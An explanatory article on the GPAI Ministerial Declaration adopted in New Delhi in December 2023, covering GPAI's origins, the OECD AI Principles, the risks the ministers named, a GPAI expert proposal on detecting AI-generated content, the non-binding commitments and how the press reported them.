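# The GPAI New Delhi Ministerial Declaration of December 2023 on generative AI risks and trustworthy AI

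## GPAI and the OECD AI Principles before December 2023

The GPAI Ministerial Declaration is a non-binding statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) approved in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. GPAI, an intergovernmental body, then had 28 countries and the European Union as members. About a year earlier, OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT, which made generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images, audio or code) familiar to the public. In 14 numbered paragraphs, the ministers named a set of risks from AI, reaffirmed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries, and described what GPAI and its members should do.

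Two later texts are easy to confuse with this one, which was officially published as GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), with no city in its title. GPAI's ministers issued the first in New Delhi in July 2024, and GPAI (2024) published it as the "2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration". It mainly announced that GPAI would combine with the OECD's own work on AI, but in it the ministers also referred to the 2023 text as their New Delhi declaration of 2023. A much larger group of countries endorsed the second, which is not a GPAI document, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The official list, OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, has four entries: Tokyo in November 2022, New Delhi in December 2023 and July 2024, and Belgrade in December 2024.

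### From a study group to a partnership

GPAI began as a Canadian and French proposal. In June 2018 Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, France's minister of higher education and research, signed the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). It called for an "international study group" that would bring together government experts, scientists, companies and civil society, work independently, and warn governments early about what AI might do to their citizens. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2018) presented the statement as a joint initiative of Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron.

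It took two years to turn the proposal into an institution. According to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, Macron announced in October 2019 that the new body would have expert centres in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD. The G7 agreed to the launch in May 2020.

GPAI started work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also gave GPAI a more practical purpose than the 2018 proposal had. It would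 carry out research and applied projects to "bridge the gap between theory and practice".

Membership nearly doubled in the next two and a half years. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined on 22 November 2022, bringing the total to 29, according to a session report from the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022). Several members, including India, Singapore, Argentina, Senegal and Serbia, did not belong to the OECD. They could join because GPAI asked applicants to endorse the OECD's AI principles, which non-OECD countries could also do.

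### How GPAI worked in 2023

In December 2023 GPAI operated under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members had revised in Tokyo the year before. These gave final authority to the Ministerial Council, a yearly meeting of ministers or their deputies. The Ministerial Council admitted new members, approved the themes of the experts' work and could issue public statements. Officials from every member also met three times a year as the Executive Council, which handled budgets, work plans and the appointment of experts. Decisions generally required a two-thirds majority, and members voted only if one of them objected, so the rules did not require unanimity for a declaration. The published text of the December 2023 declaration notes the Council's approval but has no vote count or list of signatories.

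One member led GPAI each year as Lead Chair, supported by the previous and next chairs. Japan was Lead Chair in 2023, and India took over for 2024. The Lead Chair hosted the annual summit unless members agreed otherwise, but in both 2022 and 2023 the summit took place in the incoming chair's country, so ministers met in New Delhi at the end of Japan's year.

The Multistakeholder Experts Group carried out GPAI's projects. Its members came from research, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations, and they served as individuals for three-year terms without pay from GPAI. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put their number at 100 to 150 and their expected workload at six to eight hours a month. The experts who approved a working group's report were responsible for it, so its findings were not automatically the position of GPAI's member governments. Six government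 representatives and six experts met in a Steering Committee to keep the two sides in touch.

Expert support centres and a secretariat supported this structure. Individual members set up the centres, which helped the experts run their projects. The Montréal centre covered responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre covered the future of work and innovation. A Tokyo centre was in preparation by December 2023. The secretariat, hosted by the OECD in Paris, organised the meetings of governments and prepared their documents. Members were expected to finance it in equal shares through voluntary contributions. Although GPAI was housed within the OECD, it was formally a separate entity, and its publications had to carry a disclaimer saying so.

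GPAI's rules also limited it to applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, rather than developing "high-level AI norms or policy", and excluded national defence from its work. Membership created no legal rights or obligations. The only formal sanction was expulsion, which required ministers to agree by a two-thirds majority that a member had failed to live up to the shared principles. At the Internet Governance Forum in November 2022, GPAI's representatives said that the OECD discussed policy while GPAI ran projects. The OECD had already settled the meaning of "trustworthy AI" when GPAI's ministers used the term in 2023.

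### The OECD AI Principles as they read on 13 December 2023

The OECD AI Principles are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's governing Council adopted it on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by a group of more than 50 experts. The Council amended the text on 8 November 2023, five weeks before the New Delhi declaration. That amended version applied when the declaration was made, but the text in force today also includes wider revisions from May 2024.

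Most of the Recommendation's five principles address "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and people with an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it.

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards benefits for people and the planet, including less inequality.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
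3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects adversely should get enough information to challenge the result.
4. Robustness, security and safety: a system should function properly throughout its life, even under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep its data and decisions traceable and manage its risks continuously.
5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

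Five recommendations to governments follow.

1. Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment and open datasets.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, which means infrastructure and ways of sharing data and knowledge.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, for example by letting developers test systems under controlled conditions.
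4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers whom AI displaces.
5. Co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and on measuring progress.

In November 2023, the Council amended only the definition of an "AI system" and left these ten items unchanged. The 2019 wording defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influenced real or virtual environments. The new wording describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. The Council added "content" to address generative AI.

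In a note on the change, the OECD explained that it added "content" to clarify that the Recommendation applies to systems that produce text, video or images, although content is technically a subset of the outputs already listed. This is easy to see with a chatbot, which composes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. By the OECD's account, then, the Recommendation already covered generative AI before November 2023, and the amendment clarified this.

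A less noticeable change also mattered for generative AI. The old definition referred to "human-defined" objectives, while the new one drops that phrase and allows objectives to be explicit or implicit. The OECD gave ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, since nobody programs them directly. The model acquires them partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers shape its later behaviour.

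The OECD also wanted its amended definition to match those that lawmakers were drafting, particularly in the European Union and Japan, and it adopted the definition before a fuller review of the Recommendation. As a result, the text that ministers reaffirmed in New Delhi expressly covered generative AI but contained no duties specific to it. A chatbot developer had the same general obligations of transparency, safety and accountability as a developer of credit-scoring software. The principles did not mention misinformation or disinformation until the OECD revised them in May 2024.

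The OECD AI Principles are not legally binding either. The OECD classifies a Recommendation as a "political commitment" and expects adhering governments to "do their best" to carry it out. The responsible OECD committee monitors implementation and reports to the Council, but it cannot penalise governments that do little. GPAI added no legal force, so its ministers' support for the Principles was also a voluntary commitment.

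### The Tokyo declaration of November 2022

The ministers had reaffirmed the Principles once before, in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. The Tokyo declaration is the nearest thing to a baseline for the New Delhi text, because the same body issued it eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The ministers devoted most of the 13 paragraphs of their declaration (GPAI, 2022) to the organisation itself. They welcomed four new members, the revised rules and a planned common fund for projects, and praised past work on data trusts (arrangements for sharing data under agreed safeguards), the pandemic and climate change. They addressed the dangers of AI in one sentence, opposing "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI and other technologies that was out of line with their shared values. They did not specify which uses they meant or name any particular harm, such as disinformation or job losses. The declaration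 does not mention generative AI, although image generators such as Stable Diffusion had been publicly available for some months.

GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group wrote in its *2023 MEG report* (2023) that the "unexpected release of a generative AI model" in the autumn of 2022 had affected its activities in 2023.

### Other international texts of 2023

Governments had already issued three other statements on AI in 2023 when ministers met in New Delhi, and the GPAI declaration mentions all three. The G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration, adopted in September under India's presidency, reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which the G20 had drawn from the OECD Recommendation.

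The Bletchley Declaration came out of a summit that the United Kingdom hosted on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as an agreement on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the need to act together on the safety of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems. The Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) counts as many parties as GPAI had members, but the two groups differed because China joined the declaration and was not in GPAI.

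GPAI was most closely involved in the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders began in May 2023 to discuss generative AI. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the leaders had asked their ministers to work with the OECD and GPAI. On 30 October, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. G7 digital ministers (2023) completed the package on 1 December, twelve days before the New Delhi declaration. They extended the guiding principles to everyone who develops or uses such systems, added a twelfth on responsible use, and planned joint projects on generative AI with GPAI and the OECD. The G7 presented its principles as building on the OECD's, but they are considerably more specific. Under the G7 principles, developers should, for example, identify and reduce risks before they release a system, report publicly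 on its capabilities and limitations, and, where feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

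## What the declaration says about the risks of generative and advanced AI

The New Delhi declaration addresses risk mostly in paragraph 6, which has five sentences. It is less specific than the G7's guidance for developers, but it names particular harms, which the 2022 Tokyo declaration did not.

### Paragraph 6, sentence by sentence

In the opening sentence, before discussing risks, the ministers recognised "the rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems" and the potential of these systems to generate growth, innovation and jobs. GPAI did not define "advanced AI systems", but its ministers probably meant something similar to what G7 ministers had meant in September 2023. The Cabinet Office of Japan's summary of that G7 meeting, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), shows that the G7 ministers used the phrase for a category that included generative AI and foundation models, which are large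 general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

The ministers acknowledged a need to "harness new opportunities and mitigate the risks" that come from developing, deploying and using AI. This wording covers the companies that build AI as well as the people and organisations that use it, but the ministers did not specify who should reduce the risks.

The ministers listed concerns about misinformation and disinformation, job losses, opaque or unfair AI, risks to personal data and intellectual property, and threats to human rights and democratic values. They introduced the list with "This includes", so they did not present it as complete.

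The fourth sentence concerns "equitable access to resources", which in the declaration's next paragraph means such things as computing power, datasets and software. The ministers wrote that access "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed" if societies are to benefit from AI and build competitive products of their own. Those three verbs differ greatly in strength, and a government could satisfy the sentence by only considering the matter. Concern about unequal access was common in 2023. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, pointed to the concentration of AI resources among a few multinational companies and governments. By raising access in a paragraph about risk, GPAI's ministers treated exclusion from AI as a danger alongside the harms that AI might cause.

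The declaration mentions generative AI only in the last sentence of paragraph 6, as an example of the "contemporary AI issues" that GPAI should address "through applied AI projects". It does not propose any tests or obligations specific to generative AI.

### The listed concerns and the OECD AI Principles

All of the listed concerns predate ChatGPT, but generative AI had made them more prominent by the end of 2023. The table compares them with the version of the OECD AI Principles that the OECD (2023) adopted on 8 November.

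| Concern in paragraph 6 | Connection with generative AI in 2023 | Coverage in the Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Realistic false text, images and video became easy to produce | None |
| Unemployment | Chatbots could do parts of office jobs, such as legal research and customer service | Yes: governments should support displaced workers |
| Lack of transparency and fairness | People struggled to recognise or explain AI output, and models could reproduce bias | Yes, in general terms |
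| Intellectual property | Developers trained models on copyrighted works | Preamble only |
| Personal data | Developers used personal data in training, and models could leak it | Yes: privacy and data protection |
| Human rights and democratic values | Fabricated content could harass people or mislead voters | Yes: AI actors should respect both |

Disinformation is false information spread deliberately, while misinformation can also be an honest mistake. Generative AI contributed to both. Malgieri and Kamath recount that in May 2023 a fake image of smoke at the Pentagon briefly pushed US share prices down. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had warned about deepfakes (realistic but fabricated recordings) after a video that purported to show him circulated online. Chatbots also produced confident-sounding falsehoods without anyone intending to deceive, and some of these had disrupted court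 proceedings.

There was much less evidence on unemployment. In *Generative AI Issues*, a page on its AI policy site, the OECD noted that generative AI could bring higher productivity and new jobs, and that its full effect on labour markets "remains to be seen". GPAI's ministers implied the same uncertainty by listing jobs among the benefits of AI and unemployment among the concerns.

The Principles' transparency provision already called for AI actors to make people aware of "their interactions with AI systems". This suits a chatbot, whose users can see a notice on the screen. The requirement is less clear for an AI-written article that one person generates and another posts without a label.

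RTÉ had reported in May that creators were accusing AI companies of scraping their work without permission. GPAI's members had different laws on this use of intellectual property. According to Malgieri and Kamath, Japanese law allowed developers to use copyrighted works for machine learning, while EU law let rights holders opt out of commercial data mining. In the United States the question depended on fair use, and cases were before the courts. The OECD page *Risks and Unknowns* also covers the question of who owns AI-generated works. The ministers could therefore agree that "protection of intellectual property" was a concern without agreeing on what the law should protect. The preamble to the Principles mentions intellectual property only as one of several existing legal frameworks relevant to AI.

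Personal data was less contentious. In June 2023, the G7 data protection authorities stated that developers of generative AI must comply with existing privacy laws (G7 Roundtable, 2023). They also asked developers to build privacy into their products from the start and to document their choices in a privacy impact assessment.

The concern about democratic values reflected the national elections expected in 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. Malgieri and Kamath warned that generative AI could help foreign governments and others manipulate voters. They also described harms to individuals, such as deepfake pornography and automated harassment.

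The ministers went further on misinformation and intellectual property than the Principles they reaffirmed. In a report to its governing Council in April 2024, the OECD (2024) judged the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed adding misinformation, disinformation and the risk of infringing intellectual property rights to the text.

### What the list leaves out

In paragraph 3 the ministers committed themselves to advancing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and in paragraph 8 they supported "robust protection of rights, safety, and security", but they did not mention safety in paragraph 6. Paragraphs 3 and 8 do not describe anything that might be unsafe. The declaration does not mention cyberattacks, people losing control of AI systems, or catastrophic harm. The only malicious use of AI it mentions is disinformation.

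These omissions matter less because the list of concerns is open-ended and the ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles as a whole, including the principle that systems should remain safe under foreseeable misuse. But the Principles did not address loss of control either. In its 2024 report, the OECD suggested adding a reference to mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems that risk causing undue harm, and cited the discussions at Bletchley Park as a reason.

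Six weeks before the New Delhi meeting, governments at Bletchley Park had been far more explicit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, said that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse of the most capable models, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". One reason they gave was that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict.

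The Bletchley participants also listed everyday concerns about human rights, fairness, transparency, bias and privacy, and noted the danger of deceptive content. They did not mention unemployment or intellectual property. GPAI's list is therefore broader on economic matters, but it is much narrower on safety.

Many of the same governments backed both declarations. Twelve of GPAI's 15 founding members, including India and every G7 country, took part at Bletchley. GPAI's ministers also acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration in paragraph 12 of their own. They must have known about the severe risks it describes, and their silence about those risks can be interpreted in two ways.

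One possible explanation is that the ministers were keeping to GPAI's mandate. GPAI's rules limited it to practical work, and in paragraph 13 the ministers described it as an initiative for "practical approaches" that should avoid duplicating other bodies' work. The Bletchley participants had already planned further summits and a research network on frontier AI safety. GPAI could therefore concentrate on problems such as disinformation, where its experts had projects under way, and leave the most capable models to others.

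The other interpretation is that the ministers missed an obvious opportunity to address severe risks. They began paragraph 6 with the rapid improvement of advanced AI but listed no dangers that follow from that speed. They also wanted GPAI to play "a key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance", which is a larger ambition than running projects. Practical work can also include safety, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities is an applied project.

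The mandate explains why the ministers responded with projects, but it explains their list of risks less well. Naming a risk does not create a norm or duplicate research, and the ministers named threats to democratic values, which are no easier to turn into a project than misuse or loss of control. A political explanation is also possible. Malgieri and Kamath described a perceived split in 2023 between people who stressed existential risk, mainly in the technology industry, and scholars and activists who stressed immediate harms to democracy and human rights. Nearly all the risks on GPAI's list belong with the immediate harms, but the declaration does not explain how ministers chose them.

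### How governments ranked the risks

Two OECD surveys give some indication of what worried governments at the time. For the Hiroshima process, the OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI and published the results on 7 September 2023. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the results as a snapshot of the first half of that year. Canada's privacy commissioner told parliamentarians that disinformation ranked first, copyright second and privacy third, and also named bias and discrimination among the top risks (openparliament.ca, 2023). All four have counterparts in paragraph 6.

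On the day of publication, the G7's digital ministers (2023) discussed the report at an online meeting with partners including GPAI. According to the Japanese summary, the priority risks they agreed on were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and data protection, fairness, and security and safety. GPAI's list contains all of these except security and safety, and adds unemployment and threats to human rights and democratic values. The overlap does not prove that anyone drafting the New Delhi text worked from the G7 list, even though GPAI took part in the meeting.

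The OECD's second survey went to a larger group and produced a different order of risks. In December 2023, the OECD sent a questionnaire to delegates from the 46 governments that had formally adhered to the Recommendation on AI. These "Adherents" were the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, which did not include the GPAI members India, Senegal and Serbia. Respondents chose five risks from a ready-made list. The OECD reported in April 2024 that most Adherents saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI systems. Most also considered bias, discrimination and threats to safety major risks. Three Adherents added risks of their own, including threats to human rights and democratic processes.

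The size of this survey is uncertain. The note below the chart of risks gives seven respondents, but the note below a matching chart of opportunities gives seventeen. Some governments may have answered only one of the questions, or one of the notes may be wrong, possibly because the OECD copied it from its earlier G7 questionnaire along with the two questions. "Most Adherents" could therefore mean as few as four governments if seven replied, or as few as nine if seventeen did, which is a small share of the 46 in either case.

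With that caution, the results suggest that officials saw safety as part of their own work. They ranked governance and responsible use as the most important policy priority, followed by the safety of people and the alignment of AI systems with human values. Their answers are very unlikely to have influenced the declaration, because the OECD sent out the questions in the same month that ministers approved it. But they weaken the argument that governments in general were concerned only with the kinds of harm in paragraph 6.

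### An applied project: detecting AI-generated content

GPAI's experts had been working on one of the listed concerns for some time. In July 2023, members of their project on social media governance argued in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023) that before releasing a state-of-the-art foundation model, developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its output. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the paper's 16 authors, who presented it as their personal opinion.

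Under the proposal, the developer would show before release that its detector could distinguish the model's output from other content "with a high degree of reliability". It would then offer the detector to the public free of charge. Anyone could submit an item, such as a student's essay or a social media post, and ask whether the model had generated all or part of it. The developer could choose the method, and Knott and colleagues discussed three for text:

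- A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model hides in its choice of words as it writes. A reader does not notice the pattern, but software can test for it.
- A classifier looks for statistical features that distinguish the model's writing from human writing, without any deliberate mark.
- A log is a record of everything the model has generated. The developer searches it for matches, much as a plagiarism checker searches published texts.

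The main technical objection concerns paraphrasing. If a student asks a chatbot for an essay and then has a different program reword it, the new wording disrupts the watermark and may also remove the features that a classifier recognises. Knott and colleagues replied that a developer's log of generated text appears to withstand this attack better. A paraphrase keeps most of the original meaning, so a search of the log for similar content can still find the essay.

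This reply has drawbacks. To keep such a log, a company has to store everything it generates for its users. Some of that will be private, and the ministers were also concerned about protecting personal data. A log also works only if the developer runs the model itself. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves), others can run it on their own computers and leave no record with the company.

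The proposal had a partial precedent. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, while it and outside partners studied possible misuse. Classifiers detected text from specially adapted versions of GPT-2 with an accuracy as low as 74 per cent, which rose to around 95 per cent for passages of about 200 words. Human judges were bad at detecting generated text. OpenAI was unsure whether detection would remain possible as models improved, and Knott and colleagues noted that it did not document later releases as systematically.

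They left several questions open, including how accurate a detector must be, which developers the rule should cover, and how to treat text that a person has edited. A teacher usually won't know which chatbot a student used, so someone would also have to combine many companies' detectors into one tool.

This applied GPAI project produced a proposal for legislation, not a detector. The experts expected that some companies would never supply a detector voluntarily. They thought the OECD's transparency principle supported their proposed rule in general terms but was too vague for companies to know what to do.

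The proposal has had some success since. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them*, a 2025 follow-up article by members of the same GPAI group, reports that a US Senate hearing discussed the idea in 2023 and that the EU incorporated it into the AI Act, its general law on AI. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure that their output is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The aim is the same, but this wording is looser than the proposal's requirement for a free public tool that the developer has tested before release. How much credit the group deserves is hard to say, because the European Parliament had already voted for transparency about AI-generated content in June 2023, as the group's own paper noted that year.

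Detection has improved. The group cited the organisation TrueMedia's detection tool for political images, which had a reported accuracy of around 90 per cent. Google DeepMind had tested a text watermark on some of Gemini's output and detected up to 95 per cent of the marked text. That figure does not measure how often the detector would wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated, which matters a great deal to a student whose degree depends on the result. Companies were also adopting C2PA, a standard for attaching protected information about an item's origin to the item.

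The group expected an arms race between detectors and people trying to evade them. It urged governments to help smaller companies make their output detectable. It also urged them to restrict the distribution of the most capable generative models, because developers cannot guarantee that a model's output will be detectable once others can freely run and alter the model. It therefore sided with those who advise against publishing such models' weights, though it acknowledged good arguments for publishing them.

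## What the ministers committed themselves to

GPAI's Ministerial Council approved the declaration on 13 December 2023, at its fifth meeting. Shortly before the summit opened on 12 December, India's minister of electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India was still negotiating the statement with GPAI's members, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India In Talks on Ethical AI use and Guardrails* (2023).

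Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state in the same ministry, told reporters that the Council had met for four and a half hours and adopted the declaration unanimously, according to a Press Trust of India report carried by Rediff, *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Jain's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (2023) put the discussion at four hours, and Dixit's *GPAI member countries unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration on AI* (2023) put it at about five. India TV (2023) counted 28 countries, while an Indian government page, Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 29 members, a figure that includes the European Union.

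### The commitments and their wording

The table lists the main commitments roughly from the firmest wording to the weakest.

| Paragraph | Operative words | Subject | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Reiterate our unwavering commitment" | OECD AI Principles | "as noted in GPAI's Terms of Reference" |
| 3 | "affirm our commitment to continue to work" | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI at home | "as appropriate" |
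| 5 | "affirm our commitment to supporting" | Keeping GPAI projects going and adopting relevant ones | "in line with country-specific contexts and priorities" |
| 13 | "committed to positioning" | A central role for GPAI | None |
| 14 | "reaffirm our commitment to pursuing" | A more diverse membership | "based on our shared values" |
| 11 | "committed to continuing and strengthening" | Publicity for GPAI's work, and its adoption | "wherever feasible" |
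| 9 | "embrace" | Sustainable agriculture as a GPAI priority | None |
| 7 | "support the intention of India" | Access to computing, data and software | Intellectual property and data protection law |
| 8 | "support the development" | Skills, risk management and governance | None |
| 12 | "note" and "acknowledge" | Other international texts of 2023 | None |

Because some members had not formally adhered to the OECD Recommendation, an annex to GPAI's Terms of Reference reproduces the Recommendation's ten items word for word. Applicants that had not adhered could endorse the annex instead. Paragraph 2's reference to the Terms of Reference therefore allowed all the members to reaffirm the same text. The annex leaves out the OECD's definition of an AI system, so the November 2023 amendment did not affect it.

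Paragraph 2 is also the only commitment a member can be expelled for ignoring, because GPAI's reviews of members cover only the shared principles. Expulsion is GPAI's only formal sanction. The Steering Committee or Executive Council can vote by simple majority to open a review, and the member can submit information for a written report before the ministers decide.

In paragraph 3 the ministers promised to "continue to work" within their own jurisdictions on regulations, policies, standards and "other initiatives". A government that already had an AI strategy could claim to be doing this. The wording also did not favour one approach to regulation, so the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States could all comply without changing their policies. Gateway House's *New Delhi’s quest for AI collaboration* (2023), by the former Indian ambassador Rajiv Bhatia, described the United Kingdom as favouring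 light regulation, the EU as taking a tough line with its planned AI Act, and the United States as somewhere between them.

In paragraph 5, the ministers made a more specific commitment to adopt relevant GPAI projects. A government could have done this by, for example, turning the experts' proposal on detecting AI-generated content into law. The wording also allowed a government to decide that the proposal did not suit its priorities.

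In paragraph 7 the ministers supported India's plan for "collaborative AI for global partnership". The plan involved projects to widen access to computing power, high-quality datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems). No government promised to contribute any of these things, and any sharing had to comply with existing law. For example, a government offering hospital records to researchers in another member country would first have to check that its privacy rules allowed the transfer.

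In paragraph 8, which covers managing AI as well as using it, the ministers supported the joint development of skills, infrastructure, governance mechanisms and risk management frameworks, "including among low and middle-income countries". A risk management framework is a procedure an organisation follows to identify, assess and reduce a system's risks. The ministers did not recommend a particular framework, although IMPRI's *GPAI New Delhi AI Declaration* lists one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the developments that preceded the summit.

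The ministers used a less formal verb for agriculture, but this commitment was easier to carry out because the Ministerial Council controlled the themes of the experts' work and could make agriculture a priority without new laws in any member country. In paragraph 9, the ministers described applications that would raise food production, improve soil and help farmers cope with drought, floods and climate change. They also wanted AI to promote the "inclusion and empowerment" of workers in the agricultural supply chain.

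### GPAI's independence and membership

Paragraphs 13 and 14 are about GPAI itself. The ministers committed to strengthening its "independent and unique identity" and wanted it to become a "nodal initiative", a central point that connects the work of others. They also supported more engagement with the G20, the G7, the OECD and UN bodies to avoid duplicating work.

The ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's independence when they had no agreement on who would host its Secretariat after June 2024. According to a note by the Secretariat (GPAI, 2024), the agreement under which the OECD hosted it was due to end in December 2023. Members had negotiated over a replacement during the year without success, so they backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. At the New Delhi summit, the ministers also welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. The declaration mentions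 neither the failed talks nor the working group.

In paragraph 14, the ministers promised to pursue a more diverse membership, with "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". They set no target for the number of new members and did not relax the conditions for joining. Applicants still had to convince existing members that they were committed to responsible AI. GPAI's rules already reserved one of the six government seats on the Steering Committee for an emerging or developing country.

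In paragraph 12, the ministers acknowledged "GPAI's contribution to" the G7's Hiroshima statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the G20 New Delhi declaration "as steps towards working together", but made no promise. The awkward wording could mean that GPAI had contributed to all three texts, or simply that the ministers welcomed them. Either way, GPAI members that had not joined those texts did not take on their commitments.

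### Legal force

The declaration is not a treaty and, like GPAI membership, creates no legal obligations. If a government did nothing to support India's computing plan, neither its citizens nor another member could sue it under the declaration. The ministers set no deadlines, provided no budget, requested no progress reports and assigned no body to check whether governments kept their promises.

The New Delhi declaration is not binding, and it has no ratification stage that could make it so. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, a study of 13 documents from the EU and other international bodies, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain how binding instruments on AI differ. The EU's AI Act applies directly to companies as well as governments, and people can rely on it in national courts. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that will bind countries only after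 they ratify it. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it but none had ratified it, according to the study.

The qualifications in the text make even political accountability difficult. A critic who claimed that a government had broken paragraph 3 would have to show that it had done almost nothing about trustworthy AI, or that it had failed to adopt a regulation that was plainly "appropriate". Promises about GPAI's own affairs are easier to check, since anyone can count its members or see whether its experts have started a project on agriculture.

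### What the press reported

The Indian government's public account was considerably more ambitious than the declaration itself. Rediff reported that members had affirmed a collaborative approach that would "drive a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". Chandrasekhar said that members would create AI applications in healthcare and agriculture and make the benefits of AI available to the Global South, and that GPAI would be central to the future of AI governance.

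Some of this only loosely describes what the ministers approved. They did adopt agriculture as a priority, and they referred to low and middle-income countries where Chandrasekhar spoke of the Global South. Paragraph 13 gives GPAI a "key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance". But the declaration does not mention healthcare or promise a global governance framework. Such a framework would also have been a poor fit with GPAI's practical mandate.

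Jain also reported a plan for a task force or smaller group of members to set out, over the next few months, the principles and guardrails needed to regulate AI. GPAI might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. The declaration includes no such task force or timetable. Ministers did welcome a working group at the summit, but its job was to consider how GPAI should be organised.

Chandrasekhar had spoken of a global framework before the summit. After attending the Bletchley Park meeting in November, he hoped to have one on AI safety within six to eight months, with a first discussion at the GPAI summit, according to Business Standard (2023). LatestLY (2023) quoted him as saying that it would be in place by the next AI safety summit, in South Korea. His account of the declaration may therefore have combined the agreed text with India's own plans and ministers' discussions at the summit.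 Members could have reached an unwritten understanding, but outsiders would find that much harder to verify.

Journalists had trouble checking the minister's account because many of them could not see the declaration. Jain noted on the evening of 14 December that it was not yet public, and Gateway House said the same a week later. But at least part of the wording was already circulating, because Dixit had published a sentence on the morning of 14 December that matches paragraph 3 almost word for word.

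*Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI*, an article by the Indian non-profit CyberPeace, repeats the minister's version. It presents healthcare applications and a global structure for AI safety as commitments by the signatories, and adds that India offered to host a GPAI summit on global governance so that members could complete the structure in six months. It also quotes the declaration's actual paragraph on agriculture, which makes it hard for readers to tell the agreed text from the briefing.

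CyberPeace, which cites a report in The Hindu, also recounts remarks by French and Japanese officials that are closer to the declaration. Hiroshi Yoshida, a vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry, wanted GPAI to be more inclusive and to encourage more developing countries to join, which is essentially the content of paragraph 14. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, said that members would discuss how to combine GPAI's work with the OECD's capabilities. His remark fits the call for cooperation in paragraph 13 but fits less well with the promise of an independent identity.

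### The value of a non-binding declaration

One objection to declarations like this is that governments can approve them while giving up almost nothing. GPAI's record partly supports this objection. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, found that GPAI had suffered from an unclear mission. Its experts expected to recommend policy, while governments wanted practical tools, and the confusion led to "a dearth of useful outputs". If there was little worth adopting, the promise in paragraph 5 to adopt GPAI's projects could not achieve much.

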